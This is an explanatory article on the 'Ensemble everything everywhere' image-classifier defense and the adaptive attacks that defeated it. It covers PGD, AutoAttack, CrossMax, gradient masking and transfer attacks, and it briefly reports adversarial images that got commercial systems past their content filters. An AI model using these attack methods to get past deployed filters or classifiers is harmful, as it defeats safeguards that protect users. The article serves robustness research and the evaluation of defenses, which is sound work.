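# The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense against adversarial images: its claims, the attacks on it and the corrections

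## Adversarial images and how resistance to them is measured

"Ensemble everything everywhere" is a method for building image classifiers that resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies them. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published the method in August 2024 and reported that it resisted attacks about as well as the best existing models, or better, without the usual computation-heavy training. In November 2024 Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported an attack that removed nearly all of this resistance. Fort then found an error in their code, and the corrected attack, published in February 2025, left a small part of the resistance in place. Much of the dispute was about how to measure resistance.

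An adversarial image usually looks like the original to a person, but a classifier mislabels it. For example, an attacker can shift the color values in a photograph of a dog, using a pattern computed from the model, so that the classifier labels it a cat, often with high confidence. Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect. Researchers have known of the problem since about 2013 but have not agreed on a cause.

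Fort co-wrote a recent geometric explanation of adversarial images, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). The researchers adjusted random noise until an ordinary classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They estimated that many images made this way varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible independent directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. If the images that a network labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, then every photograph of a dog has one of them close by. Across 18 networks, the more resistant ones had fewer such directions, which fits the hypothesis but is only a correlation.

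### The images and the limit on changes

Most of the results in this field come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many examples and a classifier has many more wrong classes to choose from. Each dataset includes 10,000 images reserved for testing. The images are 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers per image.

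An attacker with no restrictions could replace the dog with a cat, so researchers fix a limit in advance. The usual limit for these datasets is "L-infinity, 8/255", which means that no color value of any pixel may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. (L-infinity measures a change by its single largest component.) If a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 3, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 192 to 208, and blue from 0, where the scale ends, to 11. The attacker may use the full allowance on all three colors of every pixel at once. With up to 17 whole-number settings for each of 3,072 values, there are about 10^3,780 permitted versions of one small picture, far too many to try.

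The limit is a narrow convention. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that it does not match what real attackers do. They defend it on the grounds that a model that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, and that a precise rule makes claims testable.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and why the second is an upper bound

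Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack. Ideally, robust accuracy would measure the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. Salvatore and colleagues define it that way but note that nobody can search all the permitted changes. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails, so every published robust accuracy figure depends on the attack as well as the model.

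Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds misclassified versions of 200 of those. Robust accuracy under that attack is 70%. If a second attack succeeds on 150 of the remaining 700, the figure falls to 55%, although the model has not changed. Later attacks cannot raise it, because the model still misclassifies the 350 adversarial images already found. Both figures are therefore upper bounds on the model's resistance, and 55% is the tighter bound.

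A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. It produces an image that anyone can check by comparing it with the original, to confirm that the change is within the limit, and running the model to see the label. A failed attack may mean that no adversarial version exists, or that the attacker chose a bad step size, stopped too early or made a programming mistake. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of errors that the attacker could have corrected, and that a defense's inventors, after months of work on it, are badly placed to notice them.

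The computation required adds to the problem, since a single adversarial image can take dozens or hundreds of passes through the network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images and cut the attack from 100 steps to 40 for lack of computing power. These reductions are reasonable for comparing models with each other, but a shorter attack can only leave the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy unchanged or raise it.

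### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes that the attacker has the complete model, including its weights. This assumption follows an old rule of cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the limit around it.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label.
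3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each of the 3,072 color values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Clip the result: put any value that now lies more than 8 steps from the original back to the edge of the permitted range, and keep everything between 0 and 255.
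6. Return to step 2 and repeat, typically tens or hundreds of times.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), write this in one line, which for the L-infinity limit becomes

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and Proj the clipping.

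Clipping is always relative to the original image. If the red value starts at 120, the step size is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upward, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The next step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes direction. If the code instead applied the limit of 8 to the change from the latest image, it would allow every step, and the red value would reach 220 after 50 steps. Such an attack would succeed far more often, because exceeding the limit makes the task different and much easier.

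PGD also depends on the gradient leading it toward adversarial examples. In some models the gradient doesn't do this, even though adversarial examples lie nearby. This is called gradient masking, and it can make PGD fail on a model that has no real resistance.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Defenders used to choose their own attacks and settings, which made results hard to compare. AutoAttack instead runs a fixed sequence of four attacks: two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one that uses no gradients and only queries the model. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. AutoAttack has a separate version for models that use randomness.

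RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by this test. Because the test is unreliable for some designs, RobustBench requires that a model have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Next to each model's AutoAttack score, it lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for that model. The leading entries in 2026 are shown below, with a "MeanSparse" entry for each dataset and an undefended network for comparison.

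| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | First place | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse, second place | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | First place | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse, second place | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

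The MeanSparse rows show that a fixed test can miss weaknesses. MeanSparse is an add-on for an existing robust network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. Under AutoAttack, it seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 leader's score by about 1.5 points. When evaluators replaced the add-on's awkward gradient with a smooth approximation and ran PGD, the score fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the add-on. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. The AutoAttack column still misleads readers. Bunzel (2026), for example, uses it in *VanillaBench* and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

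An attack designed for the particular defense under test is called an adaptive attack. AutoAttack runs the same four procedures on every model, while an adaptive attacker first works out why the standard procedures might fail on this design and then changes the loss, the gradient or the search to suit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high AutoAttack score may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and that the score alone cannot distinguish them. *RobustBench*, the paper by the leaderboard's founders, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that people do not end up designing defenses around AutoAttack.

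### Thirteen defenses

By 2020 most researchers accepted that a new defense needed an adaptive test, and nearly all defense papers contained one. To check how good these tests were, Tramèr and colleagues chose a varied set of thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences. They circumvented every one, even though the defenses' creators had run adaptive attacks on almost all of them.

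One defense set all but the largest activations in each layer of the network to zero, which made the output change abruptly with the input and the gradient useless. Tramèr and colleagues recovered a usable gradient by averaging over 20,000 small changes to the input, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also gone through adversarial training, which would have given it considerable resistance by itself, so the defense had weakened it. Another defense flagged adversarial images by how their scores shifted under random noise. The attackers built images whose scores matched those of a clean image from a different class, which reduced accuracy to 17%, and to 0% once they also averaged over the noise.

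The third defense combined many small classifiers by majority vote. Its paper included no adaptive test and reported nearly 40% accuracy even when an attacker could change each color value by half the full scale. That result should have seemed suspicious, because a change of that size can turn any photograph into a uniform gray that nobody could classify. The new attack reduced the defense's accuracy to 5% at roughly the usual limit of 8/255.

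Tramèr and colleagues used known tools and looked for the simplest attack that fitted each defense. They found no single recipe that worked for all thirteen, and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. They added that the ideas behind the defenses might still have some merit. The original authors accepted the results in every case but one, where they had not replied. Carlini and Tramèr, who worked on this study, are also two of the four people who attacked "Ensemble everything everywhere" in 2024, and anyone who had followed the field would have read that defense's claims with this record in mind.

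### What had held up

Adversarial training was the main exception. Instead of adding a protective component, one trains the network on attacked images with their correct labels. Formally, the training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimize the loss under the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le 8/255} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so PGD is used to approximate it. With ten PGD steps per image, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. The resulting resistance is only empirical, but it has held up against years of stronger attacks. The 2018 model that popularized the method is still listed at 44.04% on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Later gains came largely from scale. The current CIFAR-10 leader trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images, and the CIFAR-100 leader,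 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), on 50 million.

Besides taking more computing time, the method lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture where figures for both existed, and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100.

Certified methods prove that no permitted change to a given image can alter the answer. A simple version replaces each color value with its whole permitted range (112 to 128 in place of 120) and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that each unit of the network could produce. The final layer produces the logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. If the correct class's lowest possible logit exceeds the highest of every other class, the image is safe. But the ranges widen with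 each layer, and a network that keeps them narrow classifies less well. In the comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), the best certified result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 40.39%, from a network with a clean accuracy of only 54.84%.

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Melis and colleagues proved 35.84% of the test images safe for their own model, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 36.69%, so the true figure lies between two bounds less than one point apart. They also tried to certify an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe in 1,000 seconds. Networks like that, and nearly all the models on the leaderboard, have an upper bound but no useful lower bound.

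### The field in 2026

The newest models on either CIFAR leaderboard date from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or fewer people may just be working on the problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think both are partly true. They write that research has moved to language models, while resistance to small image changes, which they call a "toy" problem, remains "largely unsolved" after a decade. Three of the four also took part in the 2024 attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", which might incline them to pessimism, but Salvatore and colleagues, with Fort on the other side of that dispute, likewise write that neural networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

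The weakness also extends well beyond small test images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on publicly available image models to alter images, then submitted those images to six commercial systems whose weights they could not see. These transfer attacks caused the systems to misidentify people or let through content their filters should have blocked, with success rates between 22% and 100%.

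## How the defense works and what its authors reported

Fort presented the defense as practice for AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He regards adversarial images as a small version of that problem. Nobody can write down the rule by which people recognize a tortoise, so researchers show a network many labeled photographs and hope that it learns the same rule. The network then agrees with people on new photographs, even very noisy ones, but a deliberate search can find a slightly altered version of almost any image on which they disagree. Fort expects similar gaps when people try to convey their values to more general systems. Images are easier to start with because the classes are fixed and good benchmarks exist.

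In a talk to alignment researchers, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said that his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made "very limited progress". He advised his audience to choose problems that don't contain adversarial examples as a special case, because otherwise they would lose. Fort cited this verdict but concluded that someone has to solve adversarial images on the way to alignment. Fort didn't expect adversarial training to do it, since it corrects mistakes one at a time and there are far too many possible images. He wanted a network that resists attacks by design, and he estimated the reduction in computation at a factor of 100 to 1,000.

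Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, base their defense on three premises: a network that sees an image at several resolutions is harder to fool with fine noise; an attack that fools a network's last layer leaves most earlier layers unfooled; and a suitable rule for combining the layers' predictions can stop any one layer from deciding the outcome. If these hold, an attacker has to fool many layers at several resolutions with one small change, and the changes that succeed should tend to make the image look like the wrong class to people as well.

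### Several resolutions at once

The method shrinks each 32 × 32 photograph to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, enlarges the small copies back to 32 × 32, and stacks them with the original. Each copy has three color channels, so the network receives 12 channels instead of the usual three. Every copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels, a small change in contrast and a small shift between color and gray.

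Each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy stands for a block of 64 pixels in the original. If an attacker raises half of the red values in that block by 8 steps and lowers the other half by 8, the changes roughly cancel in the small copy. To change the copy, the attacker has to push most of the block in the same direction, which rules out much of the fine-grained noise that fools ordinary networks. Fort and Lakshminarayanan say this reduces the number of dimensions available to the attacker.

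The paper gives the standard deviation of the added noise as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale where the full color range is 1. Even 0.1 is about 25 steps out of 255, three times the change the attacker is allowed to make. Random noise does much less damage than a directed change of the same size, but it prevents the attacker from knowing exactly what the network will receive.

The defense was inspired by microsaccades, the small involuntary jumps of the human eye. The smallest cover about 2 arcminutes, and the center of the retina can resolve about 1, so even these move the image by at least one "pixel". The usual explanation is that the jumps keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that the jumps also make vision more robust, and mention an earlier experiment in which adversarial images partly fooled people who saw them only very briefly. They didn't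 test the biological idea, and the defense doesn't depend on it.

The defense can be added to an existing network with few modifications. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152, a standard image classifier, already trained on the ImageNet collection, and gave it a new first layer for the 12 channels and a new last layer for the 10 or 100 CIFAR classes. They then trained it for a few more epochs (passes through the training images). The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, had to be small because networks trained at higher rates could reach good clean accuracy with little robust accuracy. Robust accuracy also peaked early in training and then declined.

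### Layers that fail separately

A classifier normally produces a prediction only at its last layer. To get predictions from the earlier layers, Fort and Lakshminarayanan froze an ordinary ResNet152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and trained a linear probe on each layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns the layer's internal values into logits for the ten classes.

They then attacked the full network on 128 images at the usual limit of 8/255. The network's final accuracy collapsed, but the probes on nearly all the earlier layers lost only a little accuracy. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. If the attack made the network label a dog as a car, the probes on most layers would usually still label it a dog.

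A second experiment, on 512 images, attacked one probe at a time. Accuracy fell to zero at the attacked layer and otherwise dropped mostly at neighboring layers. The layers divided roughly into early, middle and late groups, and an attack on one group didn't generally fool the others. An attack on an early layer can spare the later ones, even though they compute everything from it, presumably because the attack exploits the probe's particular weights and leaves intact much of the information that the rest of the network uses.

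Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this "adversarial layer de-correlation" and use it to build a self-ensemble, a classifier that combines predictions from several layers of one network. The evidence only weakly supports this use, because each attack targeted a single layer and its loss didn't reward fooling the others. The experiments show that such attacks don't fool other layers by accident, but an attacker who knows about the self-ensemble will target all its layers together, and only testing that attack can show how hard it is.

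Fort and Lakshminarayanan also tested combining layers by itself, on a ResNet152 and on a ViT-B/16, a network of a different design. With their combining rule, the self-ensembles kept some robust accuracy against changes of 5/255, while the last layer alone and a simple average of the layers had lost theirs by about 3/255. The scores reported at 8/255 also required the multi-resolution input.

### CrossMax

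The usual way to combine several predictors is to average their logits. An attacker can exploit this by fooling one predictor so strongly that its huge logit outweighs all the others. CrossMax, the defense's combining rule, is meant to prevent it. If $z_{n,c}$ is the logit that predictor $n$ gives to class $c$, the rule has three steps:

$$a_{n,c} = z_{n,c} - \max_{c'} z_{n,c'}$$

$$b_{n,c} = a_{n,c} - \max_{n'} a_{n',c}$$

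$$y_c = \operatorname{median}_n \, b_{n,c}$$

Step 1 subtracts each predictor's highest logit from all its logits, so that every predictor's top class scores 0 and no predictor can outweigh the others with larger logits. Step 2 subtracts, for each class, the highest value that any predictor now gives it, so that a class can't win because a single predictor scores it highly. Step 3 takes the median across predictors for each class, and the class with the highest median wins.

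This invented example uses three layers and a photograph of a dog. The attacker has made layer C classify the photograph as a car. The numbers in each cell are for dog, car and cat.

| Layer | Logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 2 | 0, −4, −3 | 0, −4, 0 |
| B | 4, 2, 0 | 0, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −1 |
| C (attacked) | 0, 20, 1 | −20, 0, −19 | −20, 0, −16 |
| Combined | Mean: 3, 7.67, 1 (car) | | Median: 0, −2, −1 (dog) |

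The mean is highest for the car because of the single logit of 20. CrossMax reduces that 20 to 0, which is no higher than the dog's score in layers A and B, and the one layer that differs from the others then doesn't change which class has the highest median.

A plain median of the original logits would also have picked the dog here (4, 2, 1), so the example doesn't show why the two subtractions are needed. Fort and Lakshminarayanan support them with an experiment. They trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10, combined them in different ways and attacked each combination at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 4% with the median alone or with only step 1 added, 22% with both subtractions in the order above, and 0% with only step 2 added or with the order reversed. They call step 2 the less intuitive one and leave the theory of why the rule works to future research.

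For self-ensembles, they replaced the median with the k-th highest value for each class, usually the third highest. Early layers are less accurate than late ones, and a median would give them too much influence.

This part of the rule comes from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by overstating what the item is worth to them. Fort and Lakshminarayanan treat the predictors as bidders, so a single very high logit doesn't set a class's score. If the attacker raises the logit of the predictor currently in third place, another predictor takes that place, and the attacker has to start on that one.

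### The reported scores

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their networks with AutoAttack's version for randomized models. It runs two variants of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 runs of the model, a technique called expectation over transformation. They used this version only at the end and did not adjust the networks to it. During development they used the standard version, which runs four attacks.

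Their best model applied CrossMax twice, once to the layers of each network and again to three self-ensembles from separate training runs. They also gave some networks light adversarial training, which attacked each image with a single gradient step where standard adversarial training might use ten. For each model, the paper also lists one figure for each of two PGD variants, and the last column of the table gives the lower of the two.

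| Dataset | Model | Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as reported | Lower single-attack figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-resolution input only | 128 | 89.17% | 41.44% | 21.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Self-ensemble | 128 | 87.14% | 53.12% | 43.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles | 128 | 90.20% | 71.88% | 68.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 128 | 87.00% | 78.13% | 72.65% |
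| CIFAR-10 | Leader at the time | 10,000 | 93.68% | 73.71% | |
| CIFAR-100 | Multi-resolution input only | 128 | 65.70% | 25.00% | 13.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-ensemble | 512 | 65.71% | 46.29% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles | 512 | 67.71% | 48.16% | 37.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 512 | 61.17% | 51.28% | 43.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Leader at the time | 10,000 | 75.22% | 42.67% | |

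On these figures, which later attacks lowered a great deal, the defense without adversarial training matched the top three CIFAR-10 models and beat the best CIFAR-100 model by about 5 points. With light adversarial training, it led by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the larger gain on the harder dataset as a sign that the approach would scale well. The defense's clean accuracy was always lower than the leaders', by 14 points for its most robust CIFAR-100 model.

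"Ensemble everything everywhere" stresses that the defense used no extra data. That is true of CIFAR-style training images, but the ResNet152 had first been trained on ImageNet. To show that this pretraining wasn't the source of the resistance, the authors trained a much smaller network, a ResNet18, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its self-ensemble had 64.06% accuracy under attack on 1,024 images, with a clean accuracy of 76.94%.

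Reported robust accuracy rose from 41.44% to 67.97% when the authors applied CrossMax to snapshots of a single CIFAR-10 network from its last three epochs, without using the intermediate layers. They found this somewhat surprising, since snapshots taken so close together should share most of their weaknesses. The gain could mean that CrossMax uses small differences between networks very well, or that it makes the network harder to fool with this particular attack.

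The scores are also uncertain because they were measured on few images. For a score $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.7188$ and $n = 128$ this is 4.0 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 64% to 80%. For the adversarially trained version it runs from about 71% to 85%. Both intervals include the leader's 73.71%, so one can't tell from the CIFAR-10 results which model is better, even if one accepts the attack as a fair test. The 512 images used for CIFAR-100 give a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval of about 44% to 52% for the 48.16% score, which is just above the leader's 42.67%. Testing took a lot of computation, so 128 images was a reasonable number during development, but it was weak evidence for claiming a record on CIFAR-10.

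The last column of the table shows a larger problem. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, so its total can't be higher than the result of any single attack. Yet the single CIFAR-100 self-ensemble has a reported score of 46.29%, well above its single-attack figure of 30.08%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan don't discuss the gap, but they describe adversarial accuracy as the accuracy when "the attacked images were fed back to the network". Their network adds fresh noise on every run, so an image it misclassified during the attack may get the right label the next time. That would explain the gap if the reported scores come from a second run.

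It is debatable which count is fairer. AutoAttack's count is harsh on a random model, because one unlucky run is enough to count an image as a failure. But the leaderboard scores use that count, and under it the defense would no longer be ahead. The best CIFAR-100 model without adversarial training would score at most 37.32%, about 5 points below the leader, and the adversarially trained version at most 43.04%, roughly level with the leader. On CIFAR-10 both versions would fall below the leader. *RobustBench* excludes random models partly because their answers vary between runs, so robust accuracy doesn't mean quite the same thing for them. It also excludes them because averaging over random runs, though often effective, is sometimes not enough to attack them properly.

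The authors released a public notebook with the defense. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) calls the notebook version a quick demonstration, significantly weaker than the ResNet152 version that combined all 54 layers.

### The check for gradient masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan knew that high robust accuracy can come from gradient masking. The most obvious possible cause was the k-th highest rule. At each step of an attack, the rule takes each class's score from a single layer, and that layer can change at the next step, so the gradient that PGD follows might keep changing direction. If the rule was only hiding adversarial examples, replacing it with a smoother rule should expose them and make robust accuracy collapse.

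"Ensemble everything everywhere" tested for accidental gradient masking on a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. The model's robust accuracy was 57.81% with both subtractions and the second-highest value for each class. It was 39.06% when an ordinary mean replaced the last step and the resulting model was attacked anew. Because much of the resistance survived, the paper concluded that the method was very likely not masking gradients by accident.

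The check was worth doing, but it isn't enough to support that conclusion. It removed one possible cause of masking but left the random noise, the shifts and the two subtractions in place, and the new score came from the same kind of standard attack whose reliability was in doubt. The score may have dropped by nearly 19 points because the mean is a worse way to combine layers, or because the k-th highest rule had been hiding some adversarial examples. Every score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the test used 64 images or a small multiple of that. With 64 images, each score would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

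In the same comparison, a plain mean of the layers, with no subtractions, scored 40.62%. So most of this model's measured resistance to the standard attack didn't depend on CrossMax, and would have to come from the multi-resolution input, the adversarial training or a weakness in the attack.

### Perturbations that people can read

The other main evidence was that attacks on this network often looked like recognizable things, whereas attacks on ordinary networks look like faint static. Fort and Lakshminarayanan propose an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", the idea that a model will be hard to fool if people can usually make sense of the changes that fool it. They reason that if the easiest way to make a network classify an image as an apple is to draw an apple, the network has learned roughly what people mean by the word, and few meaningless shortcuts remain for an attacker to use.

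To illustrate it, they altered CIFAR-100 photographs over 400 gradient steps toward a chosen class. A pear became two apples when the attack drew an edge down the middle, and the white of a cloud became the snow on a mountain. These changes could be as large as 128/255, sixteen times the usual limit, so they show what the network responds to but are little evidence of whether it resists small changes. The authors also describe an attack within the usual limit, which added a stalk to a crab whose body already resembled a mushroom cap. The network's answer went from 90% crab to 40% mushroom.

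They also started from a plain gray square and changed it until the network classified it as a given class. They published four results for each of the 100 classes to show that they hadn't picked the best ones. The same procedure produced noise with an ordinary network and suggestive patterns with the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 leader. They tested two cases across models, an apple and a girl. The other two networks also recognized the images made with their network, though one labeled the girl "woman", while each image made with the other two was recognized only by the network that had produced it. Using related methods, they turned standard classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, into simple image generators. They also altered pictures so that commercial chatbots described a sea turtle as a cannon.

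*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), in which Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr attack the defense, calls the resemblance between the perturbations and the target class perhaps more convincing evidence than the scores. Whether such perturbations indicate robustness later became part of the dispute.

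## Why the standard attacks failed and adaptive attacks succeeded

According to *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the defense's gradient mostly failed to lead PGD toward adversarial examples because of CrossMax and the random changes to the image. If so, the scores largely measured how weak the attacks were.

### Gradient masking and real robustness

A classifier $f$ is robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$ if no permitted change alters its answer:

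$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_\infty \le 8/255$$

A classifier is robust at $x$ if no permitted image fools it, regardless of its gradients. It has gradient masking at $x$ if at least one permitted image fools it, but the gradients around $x$ don't lead an attack to any such image. In both cases, PGD ends with an image that the classifier still classifies correctly.

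Suppose a defense rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Raising a red value from 115 to 116 has no effect, since both round to 112. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD never changes the image. But if the attacker is allowed to change each value by up to 8, they can raise 115 to 123, which rounds to 128, so the network's input changes by 16. The rounding has made the model easier to fool while making PGD fail. An attacker who computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there will often succeed.

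A nonzero gradient can also be useless, for instance if it is mostly random or leaves out most of the changes that would help the attack. The gradients of the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense had both problems.

### Random preprocessing

The defense alters the image at random each time it runs, so the same image has a different loss on every run. The loss looks jagged when plotted against small changes to the image. The noise is also much stronger than any permitted change. If the loss rises after a small step, the step may have helped the attack, or the new noise may just have been harder for the network. The gradient is also specific to one random draw, so a pattern computed while the image was shifted three pixels to the left may do little when the next run shifts it two pixels to the right.

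The standard remedy is expectation over transformation. If $r$ stands for all the random choices in one run, the attacker averages the gradient over $m$ runs:

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f(x, r), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(f(x, r_i), y)$$

The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$. Averaging 20 runs divides it by about 4.5 and averaging 100 runs divides it by 10, at 20 and 100 times the computation. AutoAttack's version for randomized models averages over 20 runs and still greatly overestimated this defense's robustness, so either 20 runs were too few or the randomness was only part of the problem.

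### What CrossMax hides from the attacker

In the earlier three-layer example, the logits for dog, car and cat were 5, 1 and 2 in layer A, 4, 2 and 0 in layer B, and 0, 20 and 1 in layer C, which the attacker had already fooled. CrossMax gave combined scores of 0, −2 and −1, so dog won.

Suppose the attacker now raises layer A's logit for the car from 1 to 7. The combined scores become −2, 0 and −1, so the car wins, which is what the attacker needs. The gradient does not reveal this change, because the car's combined score is the median, which at first comes from layer B. Raising layer A's logit from 1 to 1.1 therefore changes none of the three combined scores. The gradient with respect to that logit is exactly zero and stays zero until the logit reaches 3.

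If an ordinary average replaced CrossMax, each unit added to layer A's logit for the car would raise the car's score by a third of a unit. The attacker could then see from the gradient that layer A matters. The real defense combines many more layers, but its sorting and maxima likewise keep most of them from contributing to the gradient at any given moment.

### Two tests of the attack itself

In one of their two diagnostic tests for gradient masking, the attackers plotted the loss around an image with the randomness on, with the random choices fixed, and averaged over many runs. With the randomness on, the surface was jagged. Fixing the random choices gives every point the same noise, and averaging smooths the noise out, so any roughness that remains comes from the network and its combining rule. Such plots are good for finding the cause of a problem, but they cover only one or two directions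 out of 3,072 and can't show how many adversarial examples an attack has missed.

In the other test, the evaluator modifies the network slightly so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example within the limit, then runs the attack on the modified network. Any failure is therefore due to the attack. A sound attack should pass nearly every time, but the defense's original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

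The attack's failure to find an adversarial example was therefore weak evidence that this model was robust. The test doesn't show that the true robust accuracy was 60%, or any other fixed fraction, of the reported figure, because planted examples may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The result is fairly typical. In 2022, some of the same researchers applied such a test to the original evaluations of thirteen earlier defenses, and eleven failed.

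### The corrected attack, step by step

The figures below come from the corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, published in February 2025. All of them use the usual limit.

| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
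| With expectation over transformation | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| After further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of both teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD with 500 steps beat AutoAttack by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that AutoAttack's variants of PGD shorten their steps when the loss stops rising, and may do so too early when the loss changes at random. A long run with a fixed step size avoids this problem. The noise also changes at each step, so hundreds of small steps average out some of the randomness.

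The largest single drop on CIFAR-10, from 54.0% to 32.6%, came from the transfer attack. The attackers made a copy of the defense that averages its layers instead of using CrossMax, attacked the copy, and gave the resulting images to the real defense. Averaging restores the information that CrossMax hides, so the attack can work on all the layers at once.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had also swapped in an average when they checked for gradient masking. They attacked an averaging copy, $g$, of the defended model, $f$, and measured how often $g$ correctly classified the resulting images, $A_g(x)$. This is the robust accuracy of $g$ under that attack. The transfer test instead measures how often $f$ classifies $A_g(x)$ correctly. Even if $g$ keeps some accuracy when attacked, $f$ may still have adversarial examples that a direct attack on $f$ misses. To find out, they would have had to run the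 images they had already made through $f$.

The direct attack on $f$ did much worse than the transfer attack. A good direct attack should do at least as well as one computed on a different model, because the attacker can use everything about $f$. Every additional image that the transfer attack got misclassified lies within the limit, so it is an adversarial example that 500 steps of PGD on $f$ had failed to find.

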